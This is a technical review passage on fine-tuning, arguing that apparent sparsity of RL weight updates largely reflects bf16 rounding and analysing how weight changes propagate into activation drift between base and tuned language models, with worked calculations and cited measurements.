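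In both of Verma's RL runs, 0.00% of weights (to two decimal places) passed his threshold. He concludes that RL makes tiny changes everywhere and doesn't pick out a subnetwork. But his test could hardly have found one, because the threshold was too high for such small updates. For weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold is 0.0002. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight that moved in the same direction at every one of 200 steps would only just reach it. The result confirms that the individual changes were small, but a small update can still be concentrated in some weights. Verma notes that a fixed threshold selects nothing here and proposes testing the 5%, 10% or 30% of weights that moved most.

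### How rounding hides a change

In standard RL training, the optimiser keeps a master copy of the weights in float32, a format with about 24 significant bits. Before each forward pass, the software rounds this copy to bf16. The float32 values that round to the same bf16 value form a rounding cell, and moving a weight within its cell does not change the model's computation.

When fine-tuning starts from a released bf16 checkpoint, each master weight begins exactly at a bf16 value. Near 0.02, these values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight must move about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different one. An Adam step at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ ordinarily moves the weight by at most about 0.000003. The master copy records that step, but the bf16 value stays the same. Changing the bf16 value takes about twenty such steps in the same direction, or typically about 400 if the direction varies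 at random.

Larger weights have wider rounding cells, so they must move further before their stored value changes. A weight of 0.001 can reach the edge of its cell in two steps, while a normalisation weight just above 1 needs about 1,300 steps in the same direction. Rounding alone would therefore leave the normalisation weights nearly unchanged, which matches what Mukherjee and colleagues observed.

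Some training software stores weights only in bf16, with no master copy. Rounding then erases each small step immediately, so repeated small steps don't add up. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains sparsity this way. It reports that the same models trained in float32 performed equally well, but their updates were not sparse. This is the most direct evidence that the number format causes the unchanged weights, although the paper describes the comparison in only a few sentences and gives no counts.

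Two studies that aimed to reduce network traffic during RL give more detailed measurements. Large RL systems train the model on some machines and generate its attempts on others, so they must repeatedly copy the new weights from the first group to the second. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for 400 steps each, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At each step, about 99% of the weights kept the same bf16 value, even though about 99% had a nonzero gradient.

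Their explanation is that bf16 rounds away a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. At this learning rate, a normal Adam step is large enough to change only weights with magnitudes below about 0.0008, and 95–98% of the weights in these models are larger than that. The measured sparsity is even higher because gradients that keep changing sign make the steps smaller, and because many master weights are far from the point where they would round to a different bf16 value.

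Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the float32 and bf16 copies of the weights within the same runs. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 99.4–99.7% of the float32 weights changed at each step, but only 0.6–0.7% of the bf16 weights did. The result was similar for five kinds of RL training. In one run, they also measured the same optimiser updates in other formats. The share of changed weights was 2.4% in FP16, which has finer spacing than bf16 for most weights, and 0.07% in the much coarser FP8.

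### From one step to a whole run

Updates between successive steps can be 99% sparse even when the update over the whole run is much less sparse. Some of the bf16 weights that change at each step haven't changed before, so the total number of changed weights grows, but slowly, because many weights cross the same rounding boundary repeatedly. In the runs of Hu and colleagues, about three-quarters of the weights that changed at the tenth step had already changed at an earlier one. If the 0.6% of weights that change at each step were chosen at random, only about 5% would have done so.

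Mukherjee and colleagues tracked a run of PRIME, the RL method that rewards intermediate steps, through 21 checkpoints. About 7% of the weights changed between one checkpoint and the next. By the end, 20% differed from their starting values, and another 8% had changed and then returned to them. The other 72% were the same at every checkpoint, and Mukherjee and colleagues describe them as untouched throughout training. The checkpoints can't establish that, because a float32 weight could have moved at every step without moving far enough to change its rounded value.

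They also suggest that sparsity levels off at about 80%, because the PRIME curve flattened and DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% sparsity after far more steps. But a curve driven by a random walk also flattens while it continues to fall. In the bitwise recount by Zhu and colleagues, the longest runs, with more than 3,000 steps from a distilled Qwen model, left only 36–38% of weights unchanged, compared with 46–54% in three shorter runs from the same model.

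A rough calculation shows how much of the difference between RL and SFT could come from rounding alone. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with a median size of 0.0099, which is what Miahi and Belilovsky measured in Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose also that training moves every weight by a random amount, with no preference for any of them, and that the typical movement is the random-walk distance of learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. For a weight of one standard deviation (0.0147), half a cell is on average about 0.000041. The expected sparsity is then

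1 − (2/π) × arctan(typical movement / 0.000041)

| Hypothetical run | Learning rate | Steps | Typical movement | Expected sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short RL | 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 0.000017 | 75% |
| Medium RL | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.000032 | 58% |
| Long RL | 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 | 0.000055 | 41% |
| SFT with learning-rate decay | 2 × 10⁻⁵ at peak | 1,840 | 0.00053 | 5% |

These values fall within the bitwise ranges for RL and SFT, although the calculation doesn't depend on the training objective. Ordinary differences in learning rate and training length are therefore enough to make one update look sparse and the other dense. The calculation isn't fitted to particular models, whose weight sizes and learning rates vary.

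### Training only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether a model can learn just as much when only the subnetwork of changed weights is trained. They first ran DPO and PRIME as usual and recorded which weights had changed by the end. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but at each step set the gradients to zero for all weights that had not changed in the first run.

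The restricted models did at least as well as the originals. The restricted DPO model averaged 41.9 over five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 for the original, and the restricted PRIME model scored 72.2 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8. With the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, 94.0% of the final weights were the same in the two DPO models and 90.5% in the two PRIME models, and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, all of them were the same.

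Much of this agreement follows from the design. The weights outside the subnetwork had to match because they ended the first run at their starting values and the second run froze them there. If the runs were about as sparse as the corresponding released models, only about two-thirds of the weights that the second run could change ended up the same for DPO, and about three-fifths for PRIME. The tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is also very loose. At the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ used here, a random walk of 2,000 steps would move a weight by about 2 × 10⁻⁵, so most weights in the starting model would probably also be within 10⁻⁴ of their values at the end of the first run.

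Rounding also explains why the restricted training works. If a weight never moves far enough to round to a different bf16 value, the forward pass uses the same value whether or not the master copy moves. Freezing that weight doesn't change the model's outputs, so it barely affects the gradients of the other weights. Freezing could make a real difference only for the about 8% of weights whose bf16 values changed temporarily. The experiment shows that movements hidden by rounding were unnecessary for learning, but not that the visible ones had a special role from the start, because they could be identified only after the first run finished.

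A more informative control, which Mukherjee and colleagues don't report, would train a random set of weights of the same size. In Zhu and colleagues' masked runs, training a random 74% of the weights gave an average mathematics score about two points lower than training all of them. The choice of weights may therefore matter somewhat, but the model still learned most of the task with a random selection.

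### Why separate runs change the same weights

If RL relied on a fixed subnetwork in the pretrained model, independent runs should change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found such overlap between two DPO runs with different random seeds. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, and about 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other. If the second run had changed a random set of weights, the overlap would have been 36.7%.

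The overlap remained above chance when more of the training setup changed. With different training data, 67% of the weights that changed in the sparser run also changed in the denser one, against 37% expected by chance. The hardest test compared a DPO run with a PRIME run that used different data and a different seed. Of the weights that changed under DPO, 59% also changed under PRIME, against 23% expected by chance.

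Zhu and colleagues found the same tendency in five models trained with RL from the same starting model, but on different data and in some cases with different algorithms. To compare two runs, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. In the model's thirteenth block, the index was 0.58 for the query matrix and 0.55 for the attention output matrix, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 expected by chance. They interpret this overlap as a stable bias, set by the pretrained model, in where RL makes its changes.

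But the chance figures in both studies are right only if all weights are equally likely to change. Small weights have narrow cells, so they change more often in every run. Suppose half the weights each have a 66% chance of changing and the other half 7%. Two runs with nothing else in common would each change about 37% of the weights, yet about 60% of the weights changed in one run would also change in the other.

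The bell-curve calculation from the previous table can replace this made-up division. It again assumes that training moves all weights by random amounts of the same typical size, independently in each run:

| Comparison | All weights equally likely to change | Random movement with rounding | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, two seeds: overlap | 37% | 63% | 60.5% |
| DPO with PRIME: share of DPO's changes also in PRIME | 23% | 75% | 59% |
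| Five RL runs, query matrix: Jaccard index | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Five RL runs, attention output matrix: Jaccard index | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Rounding could therefore account for all of the overlap in the DPO comparisons and about four-fifths of the excess over chance in the other two. The calculation is crude and overestimates the overlap in the second row, perhaps because the 10⁻⁵ tolerance hides changes to the smallest weights, which are the most likely to change in both runs. A proper test would compare only weights of similar size, which none of these studies does. The rotation test of Zhu and colleagues can't separate the two causes either, because the rotation also changes which entries are large and which are small.

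The directions of the changes also suggest that the runs share little beyond which weights they change. *Sparsity Curse* reports on two pairs of independent RL models, one at 1.5 billion parameters and one at 7 billion. In each pair, the two models' updates were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. Although the two runs often changed the same weights, they were therefore about as likely to move them in opposite directions as in the same direction. The updates could still share a small component beneath the random movement.

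Some of the pattern may still come from a real bias. Zhu and colleagues found that the changes form stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the output matrix, so certain coordinates inside the attention heads change more than others. The stripes appeared early and stayed in the same places between steps 240 and 1,200 of a run. Those coordinates might receive more consistent gradients, or simply have smaller weights.

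### Weighing the explanations

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to near-policy data, meaning responses similar to those the model would already write. They reason that a response the model already considers likely requires little change in the weights. RL methods such as GRPO train on the model's own responses. Before preference tuning, developers often run SFT on the same data, which makes the model more likely to write responses like those in the data.

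Their best evidence comes from cases where the data and the training method suggest different levels of sparsity. SFT on correct answers sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, and a repeated version of the procedure left 69.4% unchanged. DPO on data unlike the model's own responses left only about 7% unchanged. They also ruled out an alternative explanation, the penalty that many RL recipes place on KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities differ from the starting model's. Removing that penalty from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed the sparsity only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

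However, these comparisons don't hold the learning rate and the number of steps fixed, and both have a large effect on sparsity. The proposed reason is also incomplete, because under Adam smaller gradients don't by themselves give smaller steps. Near-policy data could still matter if it made the gradients less consistent from one batch to the next. Successive updates would then cancel out more, leaving the weights closer to where they started. Training on each kind of data with the same learning rate and number of steps would test this.

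Zhu and colleagues combine three causes. RL limits how far the model's predictions can move at each step, the structure of the pretrained weights determines where the resulting changes fall, and bf16 hides the smallest ones. For the first part, they show that if a step changes the predictions by a KL divergence of at most K, its size satisfies approximately

‖step‖ ≤ √(2K / μ)

where μ measures how strongly the predictions respond to the least influential direction in which the weights can move. If some directions hardly affect the predictions, μ is close to zero and the limit allows very large steps. The bound also applies to one step at a time, so it doesn't limit the distance covered in a whole run. In practice, the learning rate usually gives a much tighter limit.

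They argue that precision can't be the whole explanation, because their software keeps the optimiser's values in float32. That would follow if every weight eventually moved far enough to round to a different bf16 value. Over a few hundred or a few thousand steps at RL learning rates, many don't, so they look unchanged in the saved bf16 checkpoint. Their own experiment supports this simpler explanation, since most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

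Miahi and Belilovsky's explanation, small steps combined with rounding, accounts for the widest range of observations. It explains why nearly every weight has a gradient but few bf16 values change, why finer formats show more changes, why sparsity falls as training continues, and why normalisation weights don't change. It also explains much of the overlap between runs. RL algorithms affect sparsity mainly by limiting the learning rate. In these GRPO experiments, training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which keeps RL in the range where rounding hides most steps. Using older training data made little difference. When the model trained on attempts from up to 31 steps earlier, more than 98.5% of the weights still kept their bf16 values at each step.

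The float32 results show that most weights do receive an update, but not that RL changes all weights equally. In float32, almost any nonzero change counts, even one far too small to matter. A better measure would be the share of the total squared update that comes from the weights that moved most. The baseline for this share is high, since even in pure Gaussian noise the largest 20% of entries by magnitude account for about 65% of the squared total. None of these studies reports the share for a float32 RL update, so a real but weaker concentration of the update in some weights remains possible.

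### What sparsity adds to the case for comparability

When both models run in bf16, a weight stored as the same 16 bits has the same value in both computations. The sparsity of the difference between a released base model and its fine-tuned version therefore correctly describes how their stored weights differ, even if it is misleading about what happened in training.

The fraction of weights that change adds little information once the relative update size is known. An update that doubles 10% of the weights and leaves the rest unchanged could have a relative size of about 32%, while one that changes every weight by 0.1% has a relative size of only 0.1%. Changing every weight by 0.0001, or a random 1% of them by 0.001, with random signs in both cases, gives the same Frobenius norm and so the same average effect on typical inputs.

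A sparse update can also change nearly every coordinate of the residual stream. Each output of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix depends on 4,096 weights. If 80% of the matrix's weights stay the same and the changes are spread evenly, about 820 of the weights behind each output change. If 99% stay the same, about 41 still change.

Knowing which weights are unchanged is more useful when they fill a whole tensor. *Sparsity Curse* finds that RL rarely changes the token embeddings or the output head and almost never changes the normalisation weights, while SFT also changes the output head substantially. If the embeddings are identical, both models start the residual stream from the same vectors on the same text. Unchanged normalisation weights add to the evidence for a shared basis. Any drift between the two models then comes from the attention and feed-forward matrices, where RL changes a substantial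 share of the weights.

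## How a change in weights becomes a change in activations

Fine-tuning changes a layer's output both by updating the layer's own weights and by changing the inputs it receives from earlier layers. The size of the weight updates puts only a loose upper bound on each effect.

### One matrix and one input

For a fixed input x, the length of the output change ΔWx satisfies

‖ΔWx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ ‖x‖

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the spectral norm. The stable rank connects it to the Frobenius norm ‖ΔW‖, which relative update size uses:

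‖ΔW‖₂ = ‖ΔW‖ / √(stable rank)

The table compares three updates to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Each update has a Frobenius norm of 1 and acts on inputs of length 1. A stable rank of 328 is 8% of the maximum, the same percentage that Altaf measured on average for the SFT update in OLMo 2 1B.

| Update | Change for a random input | Change for the most affected input |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.016 | 0.031 |
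| Stable rank 328 | 0.016 | 0.055 |
| Rank one | 0.016 | 1 |

The middle column is a root mean square, which equals 1/√4,096 at every rank. If activations pointed in random directions, the Frobenius norm would therefore be enough to predict an update's typical effect. But activations are heavily concentrated in some directions, so a rank-one update could change the output by 1 for nearly every token or by 0 for all of them.

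Sparsity does not appear in the bound. In a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, adding 1 to a single weight changes the output by 1 for one unit-length input. Adding 1/64 to each diagonal weight is an update with the same Frobenius norm, and it also leaves 99.98% of the weights unchanged, but it changes the output by only 0.016 for every unit-length input.

### Comparing the change with the original output

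A change of 0.05 matters more when the original output had length 0.1 than when it had length 10. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, give an exact formula for the relative change. Let the columns of X be a set of inputs, and define the alignment of a matrix M with them as a(M) = ‖MX‖ / (‖M‖ ‖X‖), which lies between 0 and 1. Then

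‖ΔWX‖ / ‖WX‖ = [a(ΔW) / a(W)] × ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

A 5% update changes the output by 5% only if the update and the original weights are equally well aligned with the inputs. Suppose W is a 4,096-wide matrix of random entries with a typical size of 0.02, which turns a typical unit input into an output of length 1.28. A 5% update unrelated to the input changes the output by about 5%. The change can reach 18% if the update has a stable rank of 328, and 320% if it has rank one.

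A plain gradient step on one token is perfectly aligned with that token's activation, because the gradient takes its input direction from the activation. In a large batch, the contributions of other tokens interfere. Kosson and colleagues pretrained LLaMA-style models on batches of about a million tokens and found that the ratio of the update's alignment to the weights' alignment, a(ΔW)/a(W), started high, especially in wide models, and soon fell to about 1. At that ratio, a step that changed the weights by 1% changed the layer's output by about 1%.

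That result is for single optimiser steps during pretraining, in one representative layer. Over the hundreds or thousands of steps in a fine-tuning run, any part of the update that consistently acts on the same activations builds up, so the ratio for a whole run could be well above 1.

Relative update size is especially misleading in wide networks. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (2024) notes that the weights of very wide networks hardly seem to move during training, although they move by a roughly constant amount in spectral norm. For example, a 4,096-wide random matrix with a spectral norm of 2 has a Frobenius norm of 64. A rank-one update of norm 1 is 1.6% of the matrix by Frobenius norm but 50% by spectral norm. In a 256-wide random matrix with the same spectral norm, the same update would be 6% by Frobenius norm and still 50% by spectral norm.

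### How drift passes from layer to layer

The formulas above hold the input fixed, which is realistic only for the first layer that fine-tuning changed. Let a layer of the base model add f(h; W) to the residual stream h, and let d be the drift already in the stream when it reaches that layer in the tuned model. The tuned layer receives h + d and adds f(h + d; W + ΔW). Subtracting the base model's stream from the tuned model's gives

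d(next) = d + [f(h + d; W) − f(h; W)] + [f(h + d; W + ΔW) − f(h + d; W)]

This equation is exact. The residual connection passes on the drift d unchanged. The left bracket is the base layer's response to that drift, and the right bracket is the effect of the layer's own update. When d is small, the left bracket is approximately Jd, where J is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output number changes for a small change in each input number. Writing u for the right bracket gives the drift recursion:

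d(next) ≈ (I + J)d + u

If the two models have identical embeddings, the drift starts at zero. After three layers it is approximately

u₃ + (I + J₃)u₂ + (I + J₃)(I + J₂)u₁

Each layer's own contribution therefore passes through all later layers. Here h and d include every position in the text, because attention carries drift from one position to later ones.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly splits the change in a single matrix's output into ΔWh + Wd + ΔWd, where d is the drift in the input h. The paper drops the last term because it is the product of two small changes. With a 5% update and a 10% drift, that term is about 0.5% of the output at ordinary alignment, so dropping it is reasonable, though it may not be after heavier training.

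*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) measures the two main terms, the effect of a layer's own update and the drift inherited from earlier layers, separately while training GPT models. It finds that the effect of a hidden layer's own update stays about the same as the model gets wider, while the effects of updates to the embeddings and normalisation weights shrink. Those models started from random weights, but the same method would work on a base model and its tuned version. Feeding the base model's activations into a tuned layer isolates the effect of that layer's update, and feeding the tuned model's activations into the base layer isolates the inherited drift.

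### Normalisation, attention and depth

RMSNorm divides the residual-stream vector by its length before each layer uses it, so the effect of a small drift d on the normalised vector is proportional to

(1 / ‖h‖) × (the part of d perpendicular to h)

A drift that only lengthens or shortens the vector therefore doesn't affect the layer, although it would still affect a probe that reads the raw stream. A perpendicular drift turns a long vector less than a short one. A drift of length 1 turns a vector of length 100 by 0.6 degrees and a vector of length 5 by 11 degrees. The learned normalisation weights can then amplify the drift in particular coordinates.

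Attention computes a score for each earlier position and converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, note that raising all the scores equally doesn't change these weights, and that the Jacobian of the conversion has a spectral norm of at most 1/2. Small changes in the scores therefore change the attention weights by at most half as much. The change is much smaller when a head already gives one position nearly all the weight. If two positions share the weight equally, raising one position's score by 0.2 raises its weight from 0.50 to 0.55. If that position already had a weight of 0.99, the same increase in score raises its weight only to 0.992.

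This limit applies to the attention weights and not to the scores, which are products of queries and keys and can change a lot if those vectors are long. The head then uses the weights to average information from the earlier positions. When it spreads its attention evenly over 100 positions with unrelated drifts, the average drift is a tenth as large as at a single position. But averaging does not reduce a drift common to every position, such as a constant offset that fine-tuning adds to all text.

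Moderate changes in activations can add up to a large one over many layers. Suppose the residual stream keeps a constant length through 32 layers, and the change in each layer's weights adds a drift equal to 1% of that length. If the 32 drifts point in unrelated directions, they add up to about 6%. If they all point the same way, they add up to 32%. If each layer also amplifies the drift it receives by 5%, that 32% becomes 75%, while damping by 5% per layer reduces it to 16%. In real models the stream usually grows longer with depth, so the same drift becomes a smaller fraction of its length.

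Ruscio and Thompson also compared edits to matrices that take input from the residual stream with edits to matrices that add to it, keeping the layer, direction and nominal strength the same. The two kinds of edit changed the attention scores in later layers by nearly the same amount (a ratio of 0.93–0.97). For later layers, the direction of RL's weight changes may therefore matter more than the disputed question of which attention matrices change most.

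### Whether real updates line up with real activations

Ruscio and Thompson measured how closely weight updates align with the base model's activations in 14 pairs of models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Each pair consisted of a base model and a released model trained with SFT, DPO or ORPO (another preference-tuning method). For each layer, they found the 50 directions along which the base model's activations vary most on Wikipedia text, then computed the share of the update's squared Frobenius norm that acts on those directions. For random noise in a 4,096-wide model, this share would be 50/4,096, or 1.2%.

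The updates to the query and key matrices had 2.08 times the random share on average (range 1.22 to 3.14), and the updates to the value and feed-forward input matrices had 1.36 times. Real updates are therefore more concentrated in the main activation directions than random updates, but nearly all of their squared norm lies outside those directions.

In six of the tuned checkpoints, the 50 directions held 43–61% of the activation variance. A rough estimate can assume that they hold half and that the update acts equally on all 50. A query or key update with 2.08 times the random share in those directions would then change the matrix's outputs by about 24% more than noise of the same size would. The true figure is higher if the update favours the strongest few of the 50 directions. Still, the average effect is close to that of noise and far below the worst case.

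The optimiser partly causes the weak alignment. Ruscio and Thompson trained Pythia-410M separately on Wikipedia text, with SFT and with DPO, each time from the same starting point. The raw gradients of the query and key matrices had 7.6 to 10 times the random share in the top 50 directions. For Wikipedia text, which allows the most direct comparison, the gradient's share almost exactly matched the activations' share of variance. Adam's steps had only 3.1 to 5.9 times the random share, because its rescaling evens out the differences between directions. These results support the earlier explanation that an update's input directions come from the activations, and they show how much Adam distorts them.

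The effect of an update also depends on the directions in which it changes a matrix's output. In a separate experiment on Pythia-410M, Ruscio and Thompson built a direction from the unembedding vectors of certain target words and halved its strength in every matrix that adds to the residual stream. The log-probability of the targets fell by 3.8 to 4.1 nats, to about 2% of their former probability. Edits along random directions, matched in Frobenius norm for each matrix, changed the log-probability by only 0.02 to 0.03 nats. Two weight changes of equal size can therefore differ more than a hundredfold in their effect on a particular output. However, the targeted edit also raised perplexity on unrelated text by 31–65%.

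### A random update of the same size

Altaf tested whether the size of an update determines its effect on a model. Post-training changed the weights of Qwen3-0.6B by 12.7% of their size overall, which is at the top of the range for ordinary post-training. Altaf took the base model and added random noise to every attention and feed-forward matrix, scaled so that each matrix changed by as much as it had in the real post-training. In another version, he kept the real update's singular values and randomised only its directions. He tested each model on the 1,319 problems in GSM8K.

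| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% |
| Base with random noise, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% |
| Base with the real singular values in random directions | 5.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 64.5% |
| Instruction-tuned with random noise | 11.9% |

The base versions answered after eight worked examples, and the instruction-tuned versions answered in their usual chat format. Noise made many answers run past the length limit, but this doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy. Only 7–8% of the answers that the noisy base models finished were right, compared with 63% for the unmodified base model.

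This result shows that a small update doesn't guarantee preserved function, at least when "small" means 13% or less. Knowing the update's rank as well wouldn't guarantee it either, because the random update with the real singular values had the same stable rank as the real update and matched it on every other rank measure. The real and random updates differ in their directions and in how the changes to different matrices combine.

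On Wikipedia text, however, the real update raised the base model's perplexity from 18.1 to 50.1, while the random update raised it to 33.1. When Altaf added the real update to the base model's matrices but kept the base embeddings and the base prompt, accuracy was only 19.9%. Most of those answers were cut off because the model wrote long, chat-style solutions, but 42% of the finished ones were right. The real update therefore changed the model's behaviour a lot while preserving its arithmetic. Average alignment does not explain the difference between the two updates, since the estimate from Ruscio and Thompson's measurements suggests that real updates disturb query and key outputs slightly more than noise does.

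The experiment doesn't show whether real updates usually preserve the model's internal directions. The kind of damage that noise causes would raise the loss on the training data, so training would tend to correct it. Altaf also measured accuracy and perplexity, not activations, so his results can't show whether the noise caused a very large drift or a moderate drift in directions that mattered.

The result also comes from one model, one task and one size of update. Much smaller random changes, such as rounding weights from float32 to bf16, are harmless in practice. Rounding changes the weights by roughly 0.1–0.2%, and models still work normally. The RL updates that Runwal and colleagues measured are smaller still, at 0.03%, so we could expect them to do little damage if they were random. But RL selects updates for their effect on the model's answers.

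### Predicting forgetting from weights, activations or outputs

If small weight changes preserved function, the size of the change should predict how much a fine-tuned model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a small three-layer network. They trained it on two image tasks, classifying clothing and telling even digits from odd ones. In the digit task, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could solve it in many ways. They then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

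They trained models with two versions of RL and three kinds of SFT labels, using 15 learning rates for each. Saving checkpoints during training gave them about 500 models per method. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting from that measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model to the tuned model | 0.96 |
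| KL divergence from the tuned model to the base model | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, squared and weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Activation change, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |

The measures of output change use only the new task, yet they predict forgetting on the old one. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would minimize the KL divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

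Weight change explained between a third and three-fifths of the variation in forgetting, and activation change explained no more. The weak result for activations is partly due to mixing training methods, since the relationship between activation change and forgetting differed between methods. Activation change may predict forgetting better within a single method. The comparison of KL divergence with weight and activation measures comes only from a tiny network that was not a transformer. For language models based on Qwen2.5 3B, the fit for KL divergence was 0.71.

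A model can also forget without its activations drifting. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which fine-tuning changes only the final readout, and the features it uses stay fixed. The first updates still change the predictions in proportion to the change in the training data. Training only a transformer's unembedding would likewise change its predictions without changing its residual stream. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that the residual stream has changed.

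More direct evidence on the link between weights and activations is still limited. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuned Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models have a high weight cosine with their base models and similar patterns of neuron activation. These findings are compatible with the common argument but barely test it, because the cosine can be close to 1 even after an update of 10% or more, and a proper test needs models whose weights moved by clearly different amounts. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) tracks relative weight displacement and activation shift in the same RL runs, and finds that training on GSM8K moves the weights further than training on science questions or code. Comparing the activation shifts across those tasks, on the same text, would show whether larger weight changes go with larger activation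 shifts.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from small weight changes to comparable activations needs four premises:

1. **Inherited coordinates.** The tuned model starts in the base model's coordinates, and training does not rotate them. The symmetry of the loss and the near-identical normalisation weights in tuned models both support this.
2. **Small update.** ΔW is small relative to W. This holds for most post-training, especially RL, but not for long specialist training.
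3. **Limited amplification.** The update is not strongly aligned with the model's activations, and later layers do not magnify the drift it causes. The alignment Ruscio and Thompson measured is modest on average, but an average can hide large effects on particular inputs. Magnification by later layers depends on the model and the text.
4. **Unchanged use.** The layers continue to use each direction for the same purpose. Nothing about the size of the update guarantees this.

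A fine-tuned model inherits the base model's coordinates, so the two models share directions as long as fine-tuning doesn't change how those directions are used. Activations drift little if the weight update is small and the network doesn't amplify its effect much. A tool built for the base model transfers only if its directions keep their meaning and the drift along them is small compared with the differences the tool detects.

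Ruscio and Thompson offer some evidence that activations keep the same coordinates after fine-tuning. On the same text, the 50 main activation directions of the base and tuned models largely span the same space. The average cosine of the principal angles was about 0.89 in both Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, compared with about 0.1 for random spaces. This is weaker evidence that the model uses those directions in the same way, because a direction can keep the same variance while representing something else. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) finds that SFT can rearrange the representations of named entities relative to one another instead of moving them all together, and subtracting the average drift would not undo that.

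## How far activations move in practice

Fine-tuning often moves activations by more than a tenth of their length, yet tools built for the base model usually still work on the tuned one. Both can be true if the directions in the residual stream stay the same while the model changes how strongly or in which contexts it uses them. Most of the measurements favour this explanation, but several lack the baselines needed to be conclusive.

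### The size of the drift

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compares activations at three of the 26 layers of one small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B. The base model is the instruction-tuned release, so the figures cover only a further stage of SFT. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy for each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools. Training used 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the other tasks. Chopra then ran each tuned copy and the base model on the same held-out examples from that copy's task (100, or 13 for tool calling) and averaged the cosine similarity between their residual-stream vectors over all token positions.

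| Training data | Cosine, layer 7 | Cosine, layer 13 | Cosine, layer 22 | Drift at layer 22, as a share of vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 28% |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 25% |
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 20% |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 22% |

Chopra concludes that SFT leaves the raw activations largely undisturbed, but the last column gives a different impression. Two vectors of equal length L differ by

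L × √(2 × (1 − cosine))

so a cosine of 0.96 means a difference of 28% of their length, or an angle of about 16 degrees. A cosine of 0.99 means 14%, and 0.90 means 45%. Allowing the lengths to differ hardly helps. At a cosine of 0.96, no rescaling of the tuned vector brings it closer to the base vector than 28% of the base vector's length. Because the cosines are averages, the last column gives root-mean-square values, and a few tokens could account for much of the drift.

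Chopra doesn't report how far the weights moved, but the training settings allow a rough estimate. If each optimiser step used four examples, the longer runs had 500 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Chopra used Adafactor, which rescales gradients much as Adam does. Treating the steps as a random walk gives a typical change of 0.00045, or about 2% for a weight of 0.02. A weight change of a few percent could therefore accompany an activation drift roughly ten times as large, in relative terms, by layer 22.

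The drift also appeared early. After 400 of the 2,000 MultiNLI examples, the cosine at layer 22 was already 0.971, which corresponds to 85% of the final drift. The figures for mathematics and refusals were 88% and 89%. A random walk at a constant learning rate would have covered only 45% of its final distance by then. A few consistent changes at the start of training, such as learning the format of the answers, could have produced most of the drift while the weights kept moving in no consistent direction.

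### What a large shared mean does to a cosine

A cosine near 1 can also come from a component that all tokens share. Residual-stream vectors often have a large mean, partly because a few coordinates are large at nearly every position. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared mean of length 5 and a perpendicular, token-specific part of length 1. Two tokens whose specific parts are perpendicular to each other then have a cosine of 25/26, or about 0.96. A cosine of 0.96 between the base and tuned vectors at the same token could therefore occur even if fine-tuning had replaced everything specific to that token. If the shared mean were zero, the same cosine would mean that most of the token-specific content had survived.

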